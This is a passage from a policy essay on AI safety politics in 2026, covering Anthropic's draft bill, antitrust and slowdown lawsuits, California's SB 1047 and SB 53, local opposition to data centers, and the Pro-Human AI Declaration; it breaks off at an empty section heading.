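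The charge gained support in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

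AI safety advocates were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had based the draft on ideas from its published framework and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company shows what it will settle for when it circulates a bill.

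The usual reply to the charge of capture is that a law can be limited to the largest developers. Sacks partly accepts this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies," but objected to its threshold of 10^25 computing operations. A rough calculation supports his objection. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The cost falls as chips improve, so the same threshold covers more companies every year.

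Lawmakers can prevent this by adding a minimum training cost or company revenue, neither of which becomes easier to reach as chips improve. But an exemption for small companies only addresses the fear that the rules will shut out competitors. It doesn't stop a large developer from writing weak rules for itself, which was the advocates' complaint about Anthropic's draft.

### Whether rivals may slow down together

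American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown in AI development could look like such an agreement, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Even the possibility of an investigation can keep cautious companies from cooperating on safety. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect such cooperation with an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

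In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a similar "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his call for a slowdown the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to improve AI more slowly cheats paying customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

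Anti-monopoly writers and the Trump administration were both suspicious of the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse." Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later described the request as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

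AI safety advocates could avoid this fight by asking Congress to impose the slowdown, because companies that obey a law don't need to make an agreement with each other. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. But passing a law takes much longer than a conversation between a few chief executives, and some advocates think there is little time.

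### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. No AI safety groups had joined Public Citizen in the People's AI Action Plan, but its fellow plaintiffs in the lawsuit included the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigned for the chip bills, and the Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the safety group that focuses on lawsuits.

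California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits suing AI companies say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The argument could let the nonprofits sue now, even though plaintiffs normally can't sue over an extinction that hasn't happened.

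Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building superintelligence, letting AI improve itself, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The hacking claim looks easiest to prove, because computer break-ins are already illegal and the companies have admitted some. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A judge could restrict systems that hack and still refuse to freeze development.

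Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own statements. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," and a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. In 2023, many AI ethics advocates dismissed such statements as advertising. A consumer group is now using them against the companies without needing to decide whether the executives were sincere.

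No court had ruled on the case by mid-November, but similar pressure may already have had some effect. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company paused training its most capable models, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI had also just suffered several security incidents, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the pause.

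### How SB 1047 lost the open-source developers

California's SB 1047 was meant to spare small developers. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices in the example above, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A company that modified a covered model took on the bill's duties itself only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

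Developers of covered models had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm." Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a biological weapon attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control.

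Start-ups and academics objected even though few could afford such a model. Many build products or do research with open-weight models from large companies such as Meta. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't take it back. Under SB 1047, the developer might have been liable if someone used a modified copy to cause a disaster. Opponents feared that Meta would stop releasing its best models rather than accept that risk. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded a start-up, warned that the bill would damage open-source development and academic research.

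Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the Hollywood figures who signed the letter to Newsom. They could point out that "reasonable care" is an ordinary legal standard, which would not make a developer liable for every misuse. In August 2024, Senator Wiener removed criminal penalties and a proposed new state agency, and added the $10 million threshold for modified models. These changes could not resolve the main disagreement, which was that open-source developers value weights anyone can use without permission, while AI safety advocates worry about that unrestricted use.

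OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did large investors in start-ups. AI Now, which considered the bill a narrow set of basic requirements, reported that eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom that they worried about California's "innovation economy." When Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, a threshold that supporters had added to protect small developers. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

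### What SB 53 left out

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Li, one of SB 1047's most prominent critics. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, along those lines.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, with the most duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
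| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Required for copies under the developer's control | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

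SB 53 is much easier for an open-source developer to accept, because publishing a safety framework doesn't require control over copies that other people run. A university lab has almost nothing to fear from it. To get a law passed, AI safety advocates gave up most of their power to stop a dangerous release. If a developer honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it, California has little basis to object.

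### Chinese open-weight models

SB 53 did not settle what to do about powerful open-weight models, and Chinese companies have made the question harder. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize. The chairs wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative, The Record reported.

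Open-source developers can welcome support for American open models, but many start-ups would lose useful tools if the restrictions on Chinese models spread beyond government work. Safety advocates gain little from keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts, since this does little to prevent a loss of control, and they have reason to worry about the support for American ones. No one could recall a stronger open model if someone discovered a dangerous ability after its release.

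The case for strict American limits on open weights is also weaker because users could switch to Chinese models. Limits could still gain some time as long as the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

### Surveillance and free speech

EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) have spent decades opposing surveillance and censorship. They can agree with AI safety advocates that the public needs more information about AI. EPIC has written a model chatbot law and defends states' right to regulate AI. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* objects to an order for the FTC to set aside earlier enforcement actions that "unduly burden AI innovation." The ACLU criticized President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security for leaving security agencies to police themselves, and safety advocates have a similar reason to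 distrust secret tests.

Monitoring users is much harder to agree on. A company that wants to stop someone from designing a biological weapon has to look for suspicious conversations. AI companies already analyze conversations for other purposes. In their letter against OpenAI's ballot initiative, EPIC and its allies cited the company's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, a number OpenAI can only estimate by analyzing what people write. A system that flags questions about viruses could just as easily flag questions about abortion or a protest, and police could demand the records.

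People can avoid this surveillance by running open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can read their conversations. This also means no company can notice when someone uses a model to plan an attack.

SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records about them for seven years. Few private individuals had reason to worry about this, because the threshold was about $100 million. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a government that wanted to keep catching dangerous projects would have to lower the threshold over time and watch more people.

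Free speech law could make it harder for the government to restrict the release of model weights. In the 1990s, EFF helped Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, challenge export rules that treated encryption software as a weapon. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech. Courts might treat model weights differently, because people read and discuss source code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. If judges extended the protection to weights, the government would need strong evidence of danger to forbid their publication.

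A broad ban on superintelligence raises similar objections. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls it an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. R Street favors free markets and would probably oppose a milder bill too. But civil liberties groups may also hesitate to support prison terms for research or a new department with broad powers to monitor computing.

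### Which proposals these groups could accept

Some of the positions below are inferences from what the groups have said about similar measures, and members of each group disagree.

| Proposal | Anti-monopoly groups | Civil liberties groups | Open-source developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety reports and whistleblower protection | Support | Support | Tolerate |
| Audits by evaluators that companies can't choose | Support | Support | Tolerate for the largest companies |
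| Liability for catastrophic harm | Support | Support | Fight if it covers copies that others modify |
| Identity checks on the largest cloud customers | Tolerate | Tolerate at a high threshold, otherwise fight | Tolerate at a high threshold, otherwise fight |
| Scanning private conversations for weapons work | Tolerate | Fight | Fight |
| Licenses for advanced models | Fight if only large companies can qualify | Fight if officials can decide in secret | Fight |
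| Antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown | Fight | Tolerate | Tolerate |
| Ban on releasing the most capable weights | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Legal pause on frontier development | Some support | Divided | Fight |

Safety advocates can make some of these measures more acceptable by giving outsiders access to computing power. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could let academics and start-ups do research without depending on a large AI company. Such a cluster would help them study safety and would be far too small to train a frontier model. But the law made the project depend on later funding from the legislature, so researchers could not count on getting access.

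## Local opposition to data centers and environmental groups

AI companies need data centers, and people who live near a proposed site can sometimes block it. In 2026, local opponents stopped tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers, which no AI safety law has done. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore see them as allies. Others who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that blocking a data center in one county delays a dangerous model, or worry that it pushes AI computing abroad.

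### What residents object to

Many residents expect to pay for the electricity that data centers use. A large site may need new power lines and power plants, and a utility can spread the cost across all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "the consumers of the utility" pay the bill, not the developer. According to Pew Research figures cited in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026), data centers used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and their use is projected to increase 133% by 2030.

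Residents also worry about noise, the loss of land, pollution from backup generators and the use of water to cool the chips. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers had been opposing data centers for years.

Tax breaks for data centers anger even people who live far from a site. In Texas, the sales tax exemption for data centers may cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw officials close their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. Some developers have also asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project late.

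### Where they can stop a project

Cities and counties control zoning, so they can refuse to rezone land or adopt a moratorium on all data centers while they write rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several places that acted before any developer had applied. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, banned new data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

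States control environmental permits and can delay connections to the power grid. Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause, which stops environmental permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year. Her reasons were utility bills, water and noise, according to King's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

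Texas followed in August, when Greg Abbott, its Republican governor, halted approvals until the state had audited the data centers waiting to connect to its grid. In *Data center audit lacks specifics*, Cobler (2026) reported that policy watchers were unsure the audit would do much to curb growth.

Utility commissions regulate what power companies charge, so they can make data centers pay more of the cost. Georgia's voters elect the state's utility commissioners. Voters in many towns can also decide on data centers through ballot measures.

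### How many projects they have stopped

Several organizations count the data center projects that opponents stop, using different criteria. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and includes only projects canceled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delayed projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's next count, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by Relae, a climate company.

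| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed projects | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed projects | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Stopped projects | 16, worth $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Canceled investment | At least $260 billion, about half of it since July |

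For July to September, Heatmap's figure is about twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Local bans and restrictions have spread too. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted more than 100 local governments with such rules by August, and moratorium bills in at least 15 states.

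These dollar figures probably overstate how much computing power the industry lost, because developers propose far more than they build, and some of the projects that residents stopped would have failed anyway. When Texas paused approvals, its grid operator faced requests to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than 20 times the average power that all American data centers drew in 2024.

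### The case for slowing AI through its buildings

Developers make models more capable partly by training them with more computing power, which they also need to run experiments and serve customers. If they can't find sites for their chips, they may reach dangerous capabilities later, which would give researchers and governments more time. Local opposition could cause this delay even if residents don't believe AI is dangerous. Residents also already have legal powers, while a treaty on AI could take years.

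A developer who meets local opposition can build somewhere else. When Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium, which has no force in Minnesota. Construction also moves between regions. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that Atlanta passed Northern Virginia, the traditional center of the industry, in data center construction in the first half of 2026. A national moratorium would prevent moves within the United States but make foreign sites more attractive.

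A developer can also address residents' complaints without making the model it trains any less dangerous. If it pays for its own power lines and uses less water, many residents have no further reason to object. New York's pause is meant to end this way, with rules that protect electricity customers and money for the towns that accept data centers. The pause therefore achieves less for safety advocates if the state addresses these local concerns well.

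### How much computing a delay costs

The research firm Sightline Climate found that developers worldwide planned to complete 140 data centers in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). That is an average of about 0.11 gigawatts per site.

The Pew figures imply that American data centers drew about 21 gigawatts on average in 2024 and will draw about 49 in 2030. If growth is steady, their demand will rise by 4.6 gigawatts a year, the equivalent of one average site every nine days. Blocking one site therefore delays that growth by nine days at most.

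A statewide pause has a larger effect. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* that about 40% of planned American capacity is in states that want a pause. If those states stopped 40% of a year's growth and developers built nothing extra elsewhere, the country would lose about 1.9 gigawatts, or nearly five months of growth.

Better software and chips would shorten that delay. By the same estimate, American data centers draw about 30 gigawatts in 2026, so a loss of 1.9 gigawatts is about 6%. If developers doubled what they got out of each gigawatt every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, they would make up the 6% in about five weeks.

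Even the five-week estimate may be too high. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the 2026 projects to be late because of power constraints and equipment shortages as well as local opposition, so a blocked site might have waited a year for a transformer anyway. Companies short of computing power could also reserve it for training their best models and raise prices for customers, which would slow the research that worries safety advocates least. But the estimate could be too low for a single company if residents blocked the one enormous site where that company planned to train its next model.

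### Who has tried the alliance

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the most direct attempt to join AI safety with opposition to data centers. In March 2026, a month after Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares, they introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing ones. The halt would last until Congress passes an AI law that includes government review of AI products before release and policies to prevent job losses. S&P Global (2026) wrote that the bill's breadth and vague plan suggested "theatrics," but noted that it was the first proposal for a national moratorium.

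The bill avoids one weakness of local moratoriums, since a developer couldn't end the pause by covering its own electricity costs. Congress would first have to pass an AI safety law. But the bill gives residents less than it seems to, because construction could resume once that law passed, even if their electricity bills hadn't gone down.

Environmental groups had made the same demand for different reasons. In December 2025, more than 230 organizations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium because of data centers' effects on the climate, water and electricity prices. Those concerns can be addressed without making AI safer. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects the November elections to bring more clean energy in some states and fewer gas plants at data centers.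 Climate campaigners could consider this a victory even if developers trained just as many models.

Data center protests are a practical place to organize for a pause because people there are already angry. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, from 396 to 833. Environmental harm also moved people far more than extinction did in the Social Change Lab's experiment.

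### Who rejects it

Building unions want the construction jobs, and in June their position kept AFL-CIO leaders from supporting a moratorium on data centers. Some politicians have tried to satisfy both sides. Gina Hinojosa, who ran for governor of Texas on a promise to pause data centers, also wanted a law requiring developers to "hire skilled, licensed, union labor" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Such a law would give unions as much reason to want a pause to end as to accept a short one.

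Some safety advocates would rather have the computing power in the United States, where American officials can inspect it and courts can enforce the law. A moratorium on data centers is also hard to reconcile with some safety groups' support for the GAIN AI Act, since the chips the act would have reserved for American companies would need data centers. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht and the host discussed placing AI infrastructure in friendly countries as one response to the backlash. Leicht thought a pause in AI development wouldn't work, though a coordinated slowdown might.

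President Trump said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor," according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). If Congress passed a national moratorium, he could veto it.

### The November 2026 elections

Campaigns featured data centers in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads during the midterms, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), although Leicht had told ChinaTalk in August that the midterms might still be fairly quiet on AI.

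Texas, with about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, had the most at stake. Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising an immediate data center moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. James Talarico, who wants to end the state's tax exemption for data centers, won a Senate seat. In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms also favors a pause. Democrats there took control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which power bills were a major issue.

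Maine elected Hannah Pingree, who supports the kind of moratorium that Mills vetoed. In Michigan, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed backed a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and connected data centers to the cost of living. Ohio's clearest results were local. Ten cities and villages amended their charters to restrict large data centers, several with more than 70% of the vote.

These local measures are the best evidence of what voters think of data centers, because the votes were only about data centers. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites Ballotpedia's count of 47 measures voted on in 2026 by November 4. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of them. Towns that hold such votes probably have more opposition than average, so the result doesn't show that 98% of towns would do the same.

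The statewide races are harder to interpret. Ruddock points out that they rarely depend on one issue, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. In September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that positions on data centers consistently decide elections. The industry's super PACs spent heavily with little success, but that doesn't prove that their candidates lost because of data centers.

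Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the public positions of 393 people elected to Congress. Of these, 62% supported regulation or conditional development of data centers, and 16% supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government. Among Democrats, 23% supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of Republicans. Safety advocates who join the opposition to data centers would find most of their strongest allies in Congress among Democrats, even though residents of Republican towns also object to data centers.

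### Campaigning on water while fearing extinction

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, listed the controversy over water among "fake concerns." Safety advocates who privately agree with him but repeat the complaint because it draws crowds would be dishonest and easy to catch. If a company switches to a cooling system that uses little water, residents who cared about the water can accept the project, but the advocates have to invent another objection or admit to a different motive. Journalists and legislators might then wonder whether the advocates' warnings about loss of control are sincere.

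Some concerns about water are valid, since a data center that hardly affects national supplies can still strain a dry county. An AI safety advocate can check the local facts, support residents where they are right, and say openly that AI safety is a separate reason for coming. Residents may not welcome this, because a group that has spent a year studying noise limits could reasonably fear that a speaker on human extinction will make it look foolish at a zoning hearing.

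Disclosure is an easier request for the two groups to share. Residents want to know who is behind a project, how much power it will use and what officials have promised the developer. AI safety advocates want governments to know where the largest concentrations of chips are, so that inspectors could enforce limits on training. A state could require developers to publish each site's owner and power demand, and to report its number of AI chips to regulators. Building unions would lose no jobs, and the information would remain useful even if the developer moved to the next county.

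## Joint declarations and the call for international red lines

Residents and AI safety advocates can support the same disclosure rule for data centers without meeting. A joint declaration is more demanding because each group has to sign the same text, but it shows legislators an unusual alliance before anyone has drafted a bill. Steve Bannon and a national teachers' union, for example, both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

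### How a joint statement works

One organization usually convenes the others. It pays for the meetings, chooses the guests and writes the first draft, so it has more influence over the text than any signer. Others can ask for changes, and the convener must decide whether to keep a disputed sentence if that means losing a signer. A celebrity can agree the same day, but a union or church body may need its board's approval. The text is hard to change after publication because the signers agreed to particular words.

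Vague wording makes agreement easier. A pastor, a union official and an AI researcher can all sign a sentence about keeping humans in control, and each can present it to their own members as a success. But when a legislator asks them what the law should require, they may give very different answers. Critch described similar alliances that form around one ambiguous word.

Signing a declaration is also a poor predictor of what the signer will do later. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the endorsers. One principle asked developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety, yet all three now run AI companies that are racing each other. Musk also signed the institute's 2023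 pause letter and later created his own AI laboratory (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Dawn, 2026).

### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute left AI companies out of its next attempt. In early January 2026, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. According to Nguyen, participants said that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. The meeting came after a smaller trial in Manhattan and followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The guest list is still private.

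Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, called the absence of industry a "very deliberate design choice." At other conferences, she had seen corporate interests dominate because of their size and money. Without industry present, the guests agreed quickly, but nobody had to explain how a company would comply with the principles or what compliance would cost.

Hardin reports that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, missed the meeting but helped draft the declaration.

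Every principle won the approval of at least 94% of attendees. That is impressive for such a mixed group, though Tegmark had picked the guests. Fewer may have liked the whole declaration. With 90 people, 94% approval leaves about five objectors. If each of the 33 principles had five objectors, there would be 165 objections, nearly two per person, so everyone in the room could have disliked something. The published text allows for such disagreement, since in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* the signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles.

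### Where superintelligence appears among 33 principles

The declaration groups its principles under five themes. The last column below is an inference about which partners gain most from each.

| Theme | Principles | Example | Partners it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | AI safety advocates |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No bailouts for AI corporations | Anti-monopoly groups, unions |
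| Protecting the human experience | 7 | AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith | Religious and child-safety groups |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI | Civil liberties groups, religious conservatives |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for some executives | Parents, consumer groups |

The third principle under the first theme, after two general ones about human control, would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably". Other principles under that theme would bar developers from designing systems to copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control would need an independent review before development, whereas most bills would have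 examiners wait until a model is nearly ready for release.

But the declaration omits some things safety advocates usually ask for. The principle on testing before release covers chatbots and harms such as suicidal thoughts. None of the 33 principles mentions biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks or the theft of model weights, which are the dangers security officials take most seriously. Joe Allen of Humans First told Nguyen that the attendees quickly agreed AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the final text only rules out AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

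### What the signers gave up

The signers made small concessions to each other. Conservatives accepted that companies should share AI's benefits broadly, and progressives accepted a defense of faith communities. Safety advocates accepted a principle against AI monopolies, which makes it harder for them to argue later that only a few closely watched companies should build advanced AI.

Some organizations limited their commitment in writing. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm, attached a statement that supports "the spirit" of the principles and adds eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration, and a law would have to be exact on both subjects. The Future of Life Institute at first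 counted the whole AFL-CIO as a signer but later corrected this, because the Tech Institute is a separate entity.

By the latest count on its website, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. These totals are less informative than the names, since the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) includes both the AFT and a sports photography website, and some organizations appear twice. At least 19 of the individual endorsers give the Future of Life Institute as their affiliation.

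Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, is now one of the most prominent signatories. He has endorsed criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously. His signature could help advocates hold Microsoft to these positions. It could also mean that he finds the text too general to constrain his company.

Weingarten sees the declaration as the start of a "key demanding coalition." She told Nguyen that the AFT could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but that they would be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some political opponents joined in. This works only if the groups call the same legislator about the same bill, and the declaration doesn't name a bill.

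The public can sign an even less specific version. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million signatures on *Pro Human Declaration*, a petition page that attacks "tech billionaires" such as Musk and Altman. Signers endorse a sentence that lists the declaration's five themes but not its 33 principles, so a person could sign without learning that the declaration would ban superintelligence.

### The poll of 1,004 voters

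The Future of Life Institute also commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely voters, which Tavern Research conducted on February 19 and 20. In one question, respondents chose between two visions. In the first, people stay in charge, children are safe, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI progresses fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Respondents chose the first by 80% to 10%, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters.

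Few people would choose the second vision as worded, and respondents could not pick a middle course, such as strict rules for children's chatbots and light ones for everything else. The institute reports no question about what voters would give up for these protections, such as whether they would still want a ban on superintelligence if it slowed medical research or if China refused to join. The poll shows that the principles don't put off voters of either party, which is useful for politicians to know, but it can't show that anyone would base their vote on them.

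The superintelligence ban got 69% support, the lowest figure the institute reports for any single principle it tested, although only 9% disagreed. Senator Sanders has cited a poll in which 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from*. The wording of such questions matters a great deal, because opposing an "uncontrolled" race takes a less firm opinion than supporting a ban.

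The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. A simple random sample of 1,004 has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, but the institute gives 4.7, presumably because it weighted some respondents much more heavily than others. A simple random sample of about 435 would have the same margin. The wider margin hardly matters for a result of 80% to 10%, but it makes it harder for a campaign to tell which of two principles is more popular.

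### The narrower Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, five months before the declaration, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond* gave an early count of more than 32,000 signatures.

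The declaration repeats this demand but changes "will be done" to "can be done." Scientists could agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely while doubting that a company in a hurry *will* build it that way. Under the declaration's wording, that agreement might be enough to lift the ban, and an AI company could argue that it is. It is not clear whether the drafters intended the difference.

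Many people support both texts. Hardin's list of the statement's first signers includes several who also endorsed the declaration: Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Richard Branson and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The declaration is longer and gave organizations more reason to sign. A teachers' union, for example, can justify a declaration about children and jobs to members who have never thought about superintelligence.

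The statement is harder to satisfy in part than the declaration. If Congress passed a strong law on chatbots and liability, it would meet much of the declaration but none of the statement. However, the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how to measure public support, or how powerful a model must be before it is forbidden. A government would have to settle all of this before it could enforce a ban.

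### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

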